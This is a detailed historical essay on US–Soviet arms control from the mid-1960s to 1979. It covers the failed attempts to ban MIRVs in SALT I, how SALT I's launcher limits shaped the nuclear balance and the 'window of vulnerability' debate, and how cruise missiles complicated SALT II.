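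MIRVs as a whole were harder to stop, because showing that Soviet defences were small answered only one of the arguments for them. The best chance was probably in 1964, when the Air Force's leaders were still sceptical and the Pentagon had not yet committed itself. McNamara had the authority to refuse, but he would then have had to find another answer to the demand for more missiles or persuade the military to leave some of its targets uncovered.

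## Could MIRVs have been banned in SALT I?

A ban on MIRVs had to come before either side finished testing them, because outsiders could watch flight tests but not see inside silos. According to Kieninger, US intelligence agencies told the government this in July 1968, a month before the first American test flight.

A treaty could work by banning tests, because a government would not rely on a MIRV it had not finished testing. Once a government had completed a full series of tests, it was too late for a test ban.

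By mid-June 1969 the United States had flown seven MIRV tests on Minuteman missiles and had scheduled 21 more for the next 12 months. Those 28 flights would have met Harold Brown's later estimate of how many tests a new system needed. If the 21 flights were evenly spaced, the United States would have completed about 16 of the 28 by the time the SALT talks opened in November 1969, and 24 or 25 by the start of the next round in April 1970.

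In *Preferred Limitations in SALT*, a State Department memorandum, Spiers (1970) wrote that a test ban would have to cover confidence tests, which check that an existing weapon still works. It would also have to cover tests of clusters of warheads aimed at one target, manoeuvrable warheads and some devices for confusing defences, presumably because a government could use such tests to develop MIRVs. Spiers wanted both sides to announce their remaining missile tests in advance and hold them on agreed ranges. General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had already pointed out that the Soviet Union might get around a ban by testing MIRVs on shorter-range missiles.

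### The lost year

The United States proposed a freeze on strategic weapons in 1964, when it was well ahead, and the Soviet Union refused. In January 1967, State Department experts suggested a ban on testing any new weapon, which would have covered MIRVs without naming them. The Joint Chiefs insisted that a ban on MIRV tests would need on-site inspection.

President Johnson and his secretary of state, Dean Rusk, were open to a ban but avoided mentioning it because they feared a fight with the military. The Joint Chiefs approved the American negotiating position only after the first MIRV test, which took place on 16 August 1968. The position did not include a ban, but it required the delegation to refer to Washington any Soviet proposal to halt MIRV testing.

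Raymond Garthoff, who helped draft the 1967 proposal, later argued that Johnson and Rusk would have offered to ban both MIRVs and missile defences if the Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia had not prevented the talks. Garthoff favoured a ban himself, and Johnson would have had to overrule the Joint Chiefs in his last months in office.

In November 1968 Clark Clifford, the outgoing defence secretary, predicted that the Nixon administration could take a year to get back to the point the Johnson administration had reached. The talks opened a year later. Nixon caused some of the delay by trying to make them depend on Soviet help in other disputes, above all Vietnam. The United States continued to test MIRVs in the meantime.

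### "Stop Where We Are"

In May 1969 Gerard Smith, the head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and Nixon's choice to lead the SALT delegation, circulated a plan called "Stop Where We Are". It would have held both sides to their existing missile launchers, bombers and defences, and banned MIRVs and mobile missiles. Each side could still fire its existing missiles to check that they worked, but could not test new re-entry vehicles.

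Officials from the main agencies discussed the plan on 19 June, according to the State Department's *Minutes of a Review Group Meeting*. R. Jack Smith of the CIA said the plan was the easiest option to verify because it covered so much. If a treaty banned all new tests and deployments, any that took place would be suspicious.

Laurence Lynn, of Kissinger's staff, thought that such a broad ban would also make the treaty fragile. Any unexplained Soviet activity would cause alarm, and the United States could not respond without breaking the treaty. In his example, the Soviet Union might run tests to correct a technical fault in the SS-9, its largest ICBM, and improve the missile's accuracy at the same time. Spurgeon Keeny, from Smith's agency, agreed that a treaty could slowly erode in this way.

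The agency calculated that, under the freeze, 79 per cent of American ICBMs would survive a Soviet first strike in 1978. Gerard Smith put the figure without any agreement at 44 per cent. On a force of 1,054 missiles, the difference is almost 370 missiles. Those estimates depended on guesses about how accurate Soviet missiles would be nine years later. One official thought that American missile defences could keep the lower figure from falling further.

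Major General Royal Allison, representing the Joint Chiefs, objected to any attempt to control technology, much as Crozier had at The Hague, and said it was neither feasible nor desirable. Smith answered that controlling technology was what arms control was about, and cited the 1963 treaty limiting nuclear tests. At a later meeting, on 17 July, he warned that if negotiators left some weapons unrestricted, "you divert the arms race into the permitted channels". The State Department's *Minutes of a Review Group Meeting* for that day also record Allison's view that the most comprehensive options were militarily unacceptable.

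According to the State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting*, Nixon had already dismissed the plan as a gimmick on 18 June, though he thought it might be useful as propaganda. But he also asked Wheeler why the United States shouldn't stop testing for a year. Wheeler said a pause would bother him because American missiles would have to keep single warheads. Nixon then asked whether MIRVs were important because they could hit additional targets, and Wheeler said they were. Smith argued that both countries would be worse off in ten years if both had MIRVs.

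Nixon forbade Smith to present the plan to the Soviet Union. At the exploratory talks in Helsinki that November and December, the American delegation had no authority to raise MIRVs or even to explore Soviet views on them. The Soviet delegates did not raise them either. Smith thought they might have been waiting for the Americans, who were under pressure from Congress and about to deploy the weapon.

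### The four options of April 1970

Senator Edward Brooke, a Massachusetts Republican, urged Nixon in April 1969 to propose an immediate joint halt to MIRV testing. Kissinger advised against it, saying it would tie the president's hands. The Senate later passed a Brooke resolution, by 72 votes to 6, calling for an immediate suspension of the deployment of offensive and defensive strategic weapons. The resolution put pressure on Nixon but did not bind him, and it addressed deployment rather than testing.

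The Vienna round was due to open in mid-April, and Nixon still had no agreed position. In *National Security Decision Memorandum 49*, Kissinger (1970) ordered officials to work out four options. The table adds the letters they became known by.

| Option | MIRVs | Missile defences |
|---|---|---|
| A, "limited" | Permitted | Up to the level of Safeguard, the planned American system |
| B, "comprehensive I" | Permitted | None, or one system around each capital |
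| C, "comprehensive II" | Banned | None, or one system around each capital |
| D, "reductions" | Permitted, with large phased cuts in strategic weapons | One system around each capital |

The Joint Chiefs backed A, the State Department and Smith's agency backed C, and the Defense Department backed D. Kieninger writes that Nixon told the delegation on 11 April that he favoured D, then lost interest and left the choice to Kissinger, who picked B.

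The offers made in Vienna do not fit B, which permitted MIRVs. The delegation proposed a ban on testing and deploying them, which appeared only in C. It also proposed to start from 1,710 launchers and cut 100 a year for seven years, which matches D. The dates do not fit either. The Nixon Library dates National Security Decision Memorandum 51, which contained the delegation's instructions, to 10 April, the day before the meeting at which Kieninger has Nixon still expressing a preference. The confusion may come from the limit on missile defences, since B, C and D all allowed a system around each capital. Burr (2001), in *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972*, writes that Kissinger apparently made that choice himself.

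### Two offers that did not meet

In Vienna each side proposed a ban on MIRVs that the other would not accept.

| | Testing | Production | Deployment | On-site inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American offer | Banned | Allowed | Banned | Required |
| Soviet offer | Allowed | Banned | Banned | None |

Under the American offer, Soviet engineers would have had to stop before they had a working MIRV, while American factories could have kept building and storing one that had nearly completed its tests. If the treaty had collapsed, only the United States would have had MIRVs ready to deploy. The Soviet government also rejected on-site inspection as too intrusive.

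The Soviet offer would have let the Soviet Union complete its tests while the United States kept its own MIRVs out of service. It was also impossible to verify from outside, because it did not restrict testing, the only stage outsiders could observe. Once the Soviet Union had a proven design, the United States would have had to rely on Soviet assurances that the design was not in use.

Both governments were prepared to ban MIRV deployment, and their two offers together covered every stage from testing to deployment. According to the State Department's *Round Two at Vienna, April 18–August 13, 1970*, Smith asked in May for more freedom to explore how the Soviets would react to changes in the American position. Washington instead dropped MIRVs from its proposal by the end of the round.

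The Soviet delegation renewed its offer at Helsinki on 13 November. On 1 December the government's General Advisory Committee on arms control urged Nixon to accept the Soviet ban on production and deployment and add a ban on flight tests. John McCloy chaired the committee, whose members included Rusk and Harold Brown. They pointed out that the United States had never offered a test ban without on-site inspection, and they thought such inspection would do little to increase confidence in Soviet compliance.

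The committee thought time was running out, because recent SS-9 tests suggested that the Soviet Union had begun to develop true MIRVs. It believed the new warheads might be ready to deploy within a year, though they might not be accurate enough to attack silos until the end of 1972. If testing stopped at once, the Soviet Union would be left with a primitive version.

Kissinger (1970) replied on Christmas Eve that the Soviet government had revived its proposal in a rather low-key way and did not seem seriously interested. He wrote that the Soviet delegates had been "extremely coy" when American negotiators probed. He added that Soviet deployment might already have started, and promised to consider the committee's points in an ongoing review. His doubts about Soviet interest may have been justified, but the United States still had not made the offer that would have tested it.

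### Did the White House want a refusal?

Kieninger argues that Nixon and Kissinger designed the American offer to satisfy Congress and fail in Vienna. They knew Moscow would reject on-site inspection, and leaving production unrestricted made refusal more certain. In October 1969 Nixon had told Kissinger that MIRVs were the only issue on which "we really want to hold the line". Krepon, writing for Arms Control Wonk, agrees that American intelligence could have monitored a test ban without inspectors. He thinks hard-liners in both capitals wanted to be free to build MIRVs and shaped their proposals to avoid a ban.

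The demand for inspection was at least partly sincere, since the Joint Chiefs had been making it since 1967. At the meeting of 18 June 1969, Nixon said that the United States should raise inspection and get something in return if it dropped the demand. That could have been an ordinary bargaining tactic, but over the following eighteen months the administration never offered to give up inspection in exchange for a ban on all three stages. This is the main reason for thinking that it did not want such a ban.

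A MIRV ban would also have required the Nixon administration to give up much of Safeguard, its missile defence programme. Safeguard had survived a Senate challenge in August 1969 only because Vice-President Spiro Agnew broke a tie. Spiers wrote that giving up MIRVs might not be in American interests unless both sides kept missile defences at a very low level. A nationwide defence needed large radars that took years to build. Once those were in place, a government could add interceptors quickly, and the other side would want MIRVs to get past them. Spiers considered even the full Safeguard system, with 879 interceptor launchers, too large to combine with a MIRV ban.

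Kissinger defended the decision in 1983, in Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control*. He noted that Johnson had started the programme, and gave three reasons for going ahead:

- MIRVs were the only new offensive programme with funding, at a time when the Vietnam War had made Congress hostile to military spending and the Soviet missile force was growing fast.
- The administration doubted that Soviet missiles would become accurate enough to threaten American silos in the foreseeable future.
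- The Soviet Union ignored American hints about discussing a ban.

The first argument is the most persuasive. The Soviet Union was adding missiles every year and the United States was not, so an American president who gave up MIRVs without a limit on Soviet launchers would have had little left to bargain with. But the "Stop Where We Are" proposal would have frozen Soviet launchers too, so this argument only applies to a ban on MIRVs alone.

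The second is hard to reconcile with what officials were saying in 1969. The administration publicly justified Safeguard by pointing to the SS-9 threat. That June, Kissinger's staff told him privately that 400 SS-9s with eight warheads each could send 3,200 accurate warheads against the Minuteman silos. There were 1,000 silos, so each could have been attacked three times.

His claim about hints is hard to judge. He may have given some through his private channel to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. The official delegation could not have given any at Helsinki in 1969, because Nixon had forbidden it to raise the subject.

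In May 1969 Kissinger had made a different argument to Nixon. By Burr's summary, he said that a MIRV ban would leave the United States with fewer warheads to retaliate with after a Soviet first strike. That is true if the Soviet attack does the same damage with or without a ban. But a ban would also have kept MIRVs off Soviet missiles, and by Smith's figures many more American missiles would then have survived.

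In 1974 Kissinger told reporters that he wished he had thought through the implications of "a MIRVed world" more carefully in 1969 and 1970. Krepon finds this less than candid, since everyone involved knew what would follow. The staff estimate of 3,200 warheads supports him. William Hyland, a close aide of Kissinger's, later called the refusal to ban MIRVs the key decision in the history of SALT I and said that it had harmed American security. But he doubted that Nixon and Kissinger could have won the Pentagon's agreement to both a MIRV ban and strict limits on missile defences, and then persuaded Moscow. Krepon replies that Nixon and Kissinger defied conservatives over China and eventually gave up a nationwide missile defence.

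### Would Moscow have accepted a test ban?

There is good reason to think the Soviet Union would have refused a MIRV ban. It had rejected the 1964 freeze because it was behind, and Kieninger believes that in 1967 it wanted to reach parity before negotiating. In April 1970 it specifically left testing out of its own proposal. A month earlier, Spiers had written that the United States had tested enough to deploy MIRVs that could get past Soviet defences, and that Moscow might not accept a ban that stopped it from catching up.

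The gap had looked smaller in June 1969, when Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, told Nixon he could argue that a ban would affect the two sides about equally. The Soviet Union had been testing SS-9s with three warheads each, and Laird thought it might even have moved ahead. He probably overestimated the Soviet programme, given that McCloy's committee saw the first signs of a true Soviet MIRV only in late 1970. Still, neither country had a finished weapon in mid-1969, and the United States had completed only a quarter of its planned tests.

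In the early 1970s, a ban would mainly have held back the United States, which planned to have over 7,000 warheads by 1976. Later it would have held back the Soviet Union, because the SS-9 could carry about seven times the payload of a Minuteman. Spiers estimated that without limits the Soviet Union could have 4,600 warheads by the end of the decade, 3,300 of them able to destroy hardened targets. Soviet leaders who worried about the immediate American lead had a reason to accept a ban, while those who expected to catch up had a reason to wait. After reading the case for "Stop Where We Are", Kissinger said it seemed to leave the United States better off overall, which might make it hard to negotiate.

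However, American predictions of Soviet behaviour were unreliable. Burr suggests that Nixon and Kissinger may have expected Moscow to reject the proposal to limit missile defences to the two capitals, and a rejection would have helped them ask Congress for more Safeguard sites. But the Soviet delegation showed interest immediately. Kieninger thinks Nixon missed a real opportunity, but he relies on American documents and concedes that nobody knows whether the Soviet Union would have accepted Smith's freeze.

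The best opportunity to ban MIRVs was probably in the first half of 1969. A joint pause in testing would have stopped the American programme at about seven flights while negotiators worked on a ban covering testing, production and deployment. Moscow might still have refused, but the United States would have lost only a few months on a weapon meant partly to overcome a large Soviet missile defence that did not yet exist. By April 1970, a ban on testing would have preserved a substantial American lead, so the Soviet Union was much more likely to refuse. Banning production as well would have reduced that lead but not removed it, because American engineers would have kept what they had learned.

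Kieninger thinks the last chance to ban MIRVs perhaps came in July 1971, when the chief Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, sounded out the Americans on a complete ban on missile defences. Banning defences would have removed one argument for MIRVs. But by then Minuteman IIIs had been on alert for almost a year, and a MIRV ban would have required the United States to withdraw weapons it had already deployed and let inspectors confirm the withdrawal.

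Kissinger eventually asked for a test ban. In May 1973 he proposed to Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, that both countries freeze MIRVs on land-based missiles. The freeze would have stopped Soviet tests and let the United States keep the MIRVs it had. Brezhnev flatly refused. That August Kissinger privately described the American position on MIRVs as "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward".

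## What did SALT I's launcher limits do to the nuclear balance?

Nixon and Brezhnev signed the SALT I Interim Agreement in Moscow on 26 May 1972. It was to last five years while negotiators worked on a more complete agreement. Because the two sides had failed to agree on a MIRV ban, the Interim Agreement limited launchers but not the warheads on them.

### The terms

The agreement barred both sides from starting new ICBM launchers but let them finish those already under construction. It does not state how many launchers either side had, so the totals come from American counts. The Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement* (2021), which includes the text and a commentary, gives 1,054 for the United States and an estimated 1,618 for the Soviet Union, including unfinished silos. The US government gave its NATO allies the same figures in 1973, though Kieninger puts the Soviet total at 1,607.

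A protocol sets numerical limits for submarines, including an American ceiling of 710 launchers. The U.S. Department of Defense's *SALT II*, an official history, gives that ceiling as 744.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers | 1,054 | about 1,618 |
| Submarine launchers at signature | 656 | 740 |
| Submarine launchers, maximum | 710 | 950 |
| Modern missile submarines, maximum | 44 | 62 |

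To go from the second row to the third, a country had to retire one old launcher for each new one. The United States could trade in its 54 Titan IIs. The Soviet Union could add 210 launchers, and according to Norris and Cochran's *US–USSR Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces* (1990), it had 209 obsolete ICBMs to give up, as well as launchers on old submarines. The combined ceilings therefore stayed at 1,710 for the United States and about 2,358 for the Soviet Union, whatever the mix of land-based and submarine launchers.

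One of the two rules on missile size was a promise not to enlarge silos by more than 10–15 per cent. It did not specify whether the limit applied to width, depth or both. If both grew by 15 per cent, a silo's volume would grow by about half.

The other rule, Article II, banned converting launchers for light or older ICBMs into launchers for modern heavy ones. The United States wanted to keep missiles like the SS-9 out of smaller silos, but the delegations could not agree on what counted as heavy. According to the text published by the Federation of American Scientists (1972), the American delegation announced on the day of signing that it would treat an ICBM as heavy if its volume was "significantly greater" than that of the largest light ICBM then in service. The Soviet Union had not accepted this definition and was not bound by it.

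The agreement did not limit warheads, accuracy or throw-weight (the useful weight a missile can carry). It also left out bombers, which carried almost half of American strategic warheads at the end of 1972. It did not restrict mobile ICBMs either, although the American delegation declared that deploying them would be inconsistent with the agreement's aims.

### Why launchers?

Each side could count the other's silos and submarines by satellite, but missiles were harder to count because spares could be stored indoors. Norris and Cochran cite Pentagon reports that the Soviet Union kept extra missiles and could reload some of its silos. But reloading during a nuclear war would have been difficult, so the number of launchers was a fair guide to how many missiles a country could fire at the start.

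The negotiators tied the replacement rules to events that outsiders could see. A country had to start dismantling its old launchers when the replacement submarine began sea trials.

Counting launchers also let the two countries strike a bargain despite their unequal forces. According to the Defense Department history, the higher Soviet ceilings compensated for American leads in warheads, MIRVs and accuracy. In June 1972 Kissinger told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the American lead in warheads would last the agreement's five years, even if the Soviet Union deployed MIRVs. But the agreement protected only the Soviet advantage, because it barred the United States from building more silos to catch up while leaving the Soviet Union free to develop MIRVs and better guidance.

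### Warheads under the ceilings

The table adds up Norris and Cochran's figures for land-based and submarine-launched missiles. It excludes bombers.

| End of year | US launchers | US warheads | Soviet launchers | Soviet warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 1,710 | 1,900 | 1,678 | 1,648 |
| 1972 | 1,710 | 4,028 | 2,050 | 2,005 |
| 1975 | 1,710 | 6,112 | 2,358 | 2,649 |
| 1977 | 1,710 | 6,976 | 2,405 | 3,674 |
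| 1980 | 1,646 | 7,040 | 2,388 | 6,912 |
| 1985 | 1,668 | 7,870 | 2,378 | 9,292 |

The Soviet warhead figures are estimates that assume a full load on every MIRVed missile. A cluster of warheads aimed at one target counts as a single warhead. The launcher figures include some launchers on old diesel submarines that the agreement did not cover, so they rise above 2,358. Norris and Cochran's 1997 revision raised their total for all Soviet strategic warheads by about 15 per cent for 1976 but hardly changed it for 1985.

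From the end of 1972 to the end of 1977, American missile warheads increased by 73 per cent with no new launchers, mostly because the United States fitted submarines with Poseidon missiles. The main Soviet increase came later. The Soviet Union passed the United States in ICBM warheads in 1977, the year the agreement expired, and in all missile warheads in 1981. With bombers included, the United States was still ahead in 1989. Kissinger's five-year forecast was therefore correct, but the lead he described shrank quickly afterwards.

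### Bigger missiles in the same silos

In the late 1960s Soviet leaders began a long argument over whether to keep their existing ICBMs, which sat in weak silos and were useful mainly for a first strike. They decided to put MIRVed missiles in stronger silos, so that more warheads would be available for retaliation. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, reconstructs the programme from Soviet documents. The programme produced three new missiles, known in the West as the SS-17, with four warheads, the SS-18, with eight (ten in a later version), and the SS-19, with six. The leadership chose to build all three largely to satisfy the competing design bureaus and to limit the cost of converting silos.

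The SS-18 replaced the SS-9. The SS-17 and SS-19 replaced the SS-11, a light missile that mostly carried one warhead. Engineers could fit bigger missiles into the old silos partly by changing how they were launched. In the SS-17 and SS-18, gas pushed the missile out of the silo before its main engines lit, so the silo needed less room for exhaust.

The SS-19 was much larger than the SS-11 and carried six warheads of 0.4 megatons each. It was arguably a heavy missile by the American definition, but the United States could not enforce a definition that the Soviet Union had rejected.

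The first MIRVed Soviet missiles entered service in 1974. By 1985 the three MIRVed types filled 818 silos and carried 5,840 of the Soviet Union's 6,420 ICBM warheads. Over the previous ten years, the number of Soviet ICBM launchers had fallen from 1,587 to 1,398, while the warheads on them had more than tripled.

### Two warheads for each silo

MIRVs also changed what a first strike could achieve. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 missiles, one per silo, and each warhead has a 0.8 chance of destroying the silo it attacks.

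If each missile has one warhead, the attacker can fire at every silo only once. This uses up its whole force and destroys about 800 silos, leaving the other side with about 200 missiles. Sending two warheads at every silo would take 2,000 missiles, twice as many as the attacker has.

If each missile has three warheads, the attacker needs only 667 missiles to deliver those 2,000 warheads. Each silo has a 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 probability of surviving both warheads aimed at it, so the attack destroys about 960 silos. The attacker still has 333 missiles with 999 warheads, while the defender has 40 missiles with 120.

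When two countries have equal numbers of launchers and each missile carries one warhead, the attacker ends up weaker than its victim. If the same launchers carry MIRVs, the attacker gains by striking first, so a government that expects an attack has a reason to fire its missiles before it loses them.

The 0.8 depends mainly on accuracy. Engineers measure this by circular error probable (CEP), the radius of the circle around the target within which half the warheads land. If the misses follow a bell curve that is the same in every direction, the chance that a warhead destroys the silo is

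P = 1 − 0.5^((R/CEP)²)

where R is the distance within which the explosion would destroy it. A warhead has a 0.8 chance when R is about 1.5 times the CEP. If the CEP doubles, the chance falls to 0.33, and two warheads per silo destroy about 550 silos instead of 960. Because R grows with the cube root of the explosive yield, a designer would need eight times the yield to make up for that loss of accuracy.

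The Defense Secretary's office argued in 1972 that nothing would protect the Minuteman force for long without limits on the accuracy of Soviet missiles. Missiles with better guidance could use smaller warheads, so a cap on throw-weight would gradually lose its effect. But accuracy is hard to measure from outside, and American intelligence later misjudged it badly.

The calculation also assumes that the two warheads succeed or fail independently. If a missile fails at launch, it loses all its warheads, so a planner would aim warheads from different missiles at each silo. The first explosion might also destroy or deflect the second warhead. If no second warhead got through, the attack would destroy 800 silos, the same number as with one warhead per silo.

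Such problems made some American officers sceptical in 1972. The Joint Chiefs of Staff considered the SS-9's reliability, its accuracy and the atmosphere's effects on its warheads, and judged a first strike on Minuteman "extremely difficult, if not impossible". The Air Force, which operated Minuteman, thought the danger was grossly exaggerated.

### The "window of vulnerability"

By the late 1970s many American analysts believed the danger was close. A common claim was that the Soviet Union would soon be able to destroy about 90 per cent of American ICBMs with as few as 210 of its own. This was plausible on paper, since 210 SS-18s, each with ten warheads, would carry 2,100 warheads, almost two for each of the 1,054 American silos. In 1978 US intelligence projected that by 1988 no more than about 17 of the 1,000 Minuteman silos would survive such an attack.

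The United States planned to have new missiles in service by the mid to late 1980s. Analysts called the dangerous years before then a window of vulnerability. Kissinger expected five to seven such years, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Soviet Vulnerabilities*. The article was sceptical and pointed out that the theory was exclusively Western.

People who worried about the "window of vulnerability" argued that a Soviet attack would leave some American weapons intact but destroy the only missiles accurate enough to hit the remaining Soviet silos. James Schlesinger, the defence secretary, dismissed the submarine-launched Poseidon missile in 1974 because its low yield and limited accuracy made it useless against silos. Those worried about the window argued that the president could then retaliate only against cities, and that the Soviet Union would still have enough missiles to destroy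 American cities in return. They thought Soviet leaders could use this threat to win a political crisis without firing anything.

Podvig's documents show that Soviet missiles were less accurate than the Americans thought. They come from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Communist Party's leadership on the defence industry. In 1977 the Soviet Union began testing improved versions of its three MIRVed missiles. US intelligence estimated their CEP, the radius within which half the warheads should land, at 220 to 280 metres, while Soviet planners, using flight-test results, put it at 350 to 400 metres.

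Under the formula, if two warheads with a CEP of 250 metres have an 80 per cent chance of destroying a silo, two with a CEP of 375 metres have only about a 51 per cent chance, even if every missile works. Using the actual Soviet force and its yields, Podvig calculated that in 1991 the Soviet Union barely reached the capability that American intelligence had credited it with ten years earlier. Even the Soviet accuracy figures may be too favourable, because the tests covered about 6,300 kilometres and an attack would have had to cover 8,000 to 9,000.

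An attack on silos would also have missed most American warheads. At the end of 1980, ICBMs carried 2,144 of the country's 10,608 strategic warheads, or about a fifth. The United States kept roughly 60 per cent of its operational missile submarines at sea, which implies that about 2,900 submarine warheads were out of reach. According to an intelligence estimate from that year, the submarines and bombers could destroy more than 70 per cent of the Soviet Union's economic value. A Soviet leader planning a first strike would have had to be confident that the American president would choose not to use those submarines and bombers.

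The Soviet Union was more exposed. It had about two-thirds of its strategic warheads on ICBMs and kept only 15 to 20 per cent of its missile submarines at sea. In 1979 about 41 per cent of its silos could withstand no more than 150 pounds of pressure per square inch, while the lowest American estimate of Soviet silo strength was 5,000. Podvig calculates that about 300 of its 1,400 or so ICBMs would have survived an American first strike.

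In 1983 a presidential commission led by Brent Scowcroft concluded that a disarming Soviet attack was virtually impossible. It recommended putting the new MX missile, which carried ten warheads, in existing Minuteman silos.

Podvig goes further and argues that the Soviet Union never sought the ability to carry out a successful first strike. It spent heavily on stronger silos, mobile missiles and radiation-resistant electronics, and did not deploy a guided warhead that would have greatly improved accuracy. Former Soviet officials gave a similar account in the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials*. They recalled a 1968 Defence Ministry study that found Moscow could not win a nuclear war even by attacking first.

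This evidence about intentions is weaker than the flight-test data. Officials recalling their plans after the Cold War had reason to present them as defensive, and Podvig acknowledges that better accuracy was a main goal of the improved missiles. In 1988 the Soviet Union deployed missiles with a CEP of about 220 metres. American intelligence had correctly predicted that Soviet missiles would become more accurate, but expected this about ten years too early.

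### Permitted or caused?

The Interim Agreement permitted all of this growth in missile warheads. The Defense Department history judges that it also made the arms race worse, because it allowed modernisation and did not limit MIRVs. Kieninger agrees that it spurred the build-up. The Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons* (2020) concludes only that early agreements did little to reduce Soviet forces, since the Soviet Union deployed missiles with multiple warheads.

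The dates support the more modest view. In 1970 the United States already planned to have more than 7,000 warheads by 1976, and its missiles carried 6,832 at the end of 1976. Soviet designers began work on all three MIRVed missiles in 1969–70. During the debate of those years, Soviet planners set a goal of 6,200 to 6,500 ICBM warheads by the early 1980s and intended to stop there. Norris and Cochran count 6,270 Soviet ICBM warheads in 1983. The highest American projection in 1974 had been 14,000 by the mid-1980s.

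The freeze may even have kept the Soviet total down. The Soviet Union added almost 500 ICBM launchers between 1969 and 1972, but only 40 over the next three years, and then the number fell. Without a limit, it could have put the new missiles in new silos and kept more of the old missiles. How many it would have built is uncertain, because Podvig thinks the cost of converting silos was already the main constraint on deployment.

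SALT I created some pressure in Washington for more weapons. The Joint Chiefs made their support for the talks conditional on continued research and development of new strategic weapons. The unequal ceilings were also hard to defend to voters. In May 1972 Marshall Wright, an official who handled relations with Congress, warned the White House that only the most sophisticated 5 per cent of Americans would accept the explanation that the Soviet Union had an active missile-building programme and the United States did not. The rest, he predicted, would ask why the United States didn't have one too.

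## Why did cruise missiles strain SALT II?

SALT II negotiators set out to limit improvements that SALT I had left unrestricted. Talks began in November 1972 and made little progress for two years. Congress now insisted on equal numbers for both sides. Schlesinger also wanted rough equality in throw-weight, according to the U.S. Department of Defense history, because he feared what large Soviet missiles could do once they had MIRVs and better guidance. The Soviet Union wanted to keep its higher ceilings and to count nuclear-capable U.S. aircraft based in and around Europe toward the American total.

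In November 1974 President Gerald Ford and Brezhnev agreed at Vladivostok on the outline of a treaty. Each country could have 2,400 strategic delivery vehicles, counting ICBM launchers, submarine launchers and heavy bombers. Up to 1,320 of the missile launchers could hold MIRVed missiles. Throw-weight stayed unlimited. Turning the outline into a treaty took another four and a half years, and cruise missiles caused much of the delay.

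### The rules on quality

President Jimmy Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna on 18 June 1979. These were its main ceilings, from the text in the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1979):

| What counted | Limit for each side |
|---|---|
| All strategic delivery vehicles | 2,400, then 2,250 from 1981 |
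| MIRVed missiles, plus bombers equipped for long-range cruise missiles | 1,320 |
| MIRVed missiles | 1,200 |
| MIRVed ICBMs | 820 |

American officials had expected to recognise MIRVed missiles by the changes their silos needed. But the Soviet Union first deployed a single-warhead version of the SS-18, so a rebuilt silo was no longer proof that its missile had MIRVs. The "once MIRVed, all MIRVed" rule solved this problem by counting both versions as MIRVed.

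SALT II barred each side from putting more warheads on an existing type of ICBM than it had tested on that type by 1 May 1979. The limit for the SS-18 was ten. In some American projections, a missile of that size could eventually carry 20, 30 or even 40, so the cap held 300 such missiles to 3,000 warheads instead of perhaps 9,000. The treaty also barred a missile from practising more releases than its limit, even if no warhead was actually released. The United States promised to keep the Minuteman III at three warheads, below its tested maximum.

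SALT II allowed each side one new type of light ICBM, with up to ten warheads. The negotiators therefore had to define "new", as the Hague delegates had failed to do for rifles. They counted an ICBM as new if it differed from existing ones in its number of stages or type of propellant, or by more than 5 per cent in length, diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight. The Soviet Union had first asked to be free to make missiles up to 20 per cent smaller. The definition did not cover guidance, so either country could still make an old missile more accurate.

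The treaty also settled two arguments left over from SALT I. It limited growth in a silo's volume to 32 per cent, the amount that a 15 per cent increase in diameter alone would produce. It defined a heavy ICBM as one larger than the largest light ICBM already deployed. The largest light ICBM was the SS-19, so the United States had agreed to count the missile it had complained about most as light.

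Missiles under test send performance data to the ground by radio, and each side intercepted the other's transmissions. The treaty allowed each side to encrypt this data unless doing so impeded verification. But a side that could not read a signal would have had trouble proving that it contained anything relevant to verification.

These rules suited large missiles that were tested on long flights and kept in fixed silos or in submarines built to carry them, but they were much less useful for cruise missiles, which could fit in a torpedo tube.

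### A missile that could be almost anything

A cruise missile is a small pilotless aircraft with a warhead. The Pentagon proposed a long-range one in June 1972, within a month of SALT I's signing. Huisken (1980), in *The Cruise Missile and Arms Control*, finds no convincing military case for it at the time. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird wanted to show that the United States would match the Soviet build-up, and officials also saw the missile as something to bargain with.

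The submarine version was just over 20 feet long and 21 inches wide. It flew at about 530 miles an hour, less than 200 feet above the ground, and looked about as large as a seagull on radar. It steered by comparing the height of the land below with maps in its computer. After a flight of up to 2,000 miles, it was expected to come within 100 to 300 feet of its target. Nelson Rockefeller, Ford's vice-president, thought that even a faster version able to cross an ocean would cost a few million dollars, compared with tens of millions for a ballistic missile.

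The cruise missile versions for aircraft, ships and trucks shared an engine and a guidance system, and might look identical. Each could in principle carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead. Range was also hard to judge from outside, because it depended on fuel, payload and route, and a test flight could stop well short of the maximum. Kissinger pointed out in 1976 that the United States could test a missile with a heavy warhead within an agreed range and still be able to send a lighter warhead much further.

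Submarines show how large the uncertainty could be. The US Navy planned to put two or three nuclear cruise missiles on each attack submarine, and it had nearly 100 submarines that might carry them, for a total of 200 to 300 missiles. But each submarine had room for more than 20, so a cautious Soviet planner would have had to allow for about 2,000.

American officials estimated that a Soviet defence against bomber-launched cruise missiles would cost about $60 billion, nearly ten times as much as the missiles. Huisken considers this estimate too high, since the Soviet Union was already building defences against low-flying bombers. The Soviet Union still had good reason to want the missiles limited.

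### One missing word at Vladivostok

The dispute began with the Vladivostok agreement. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* for 24 November 1974 records Ford's offer to count any "ballistic" missile with a range over 700 kilometres carried on an aircraft. Brezhnev repeated the offer using the same word. He then countered with a threshold of 600 kilometres, but spoke only of "missiles". When he summed up the agreement later that day, he again left out "ballistic". None of the Americans corrected him, and Kissinger promised to record the terms "exactly as the General Secretary has summed it up".

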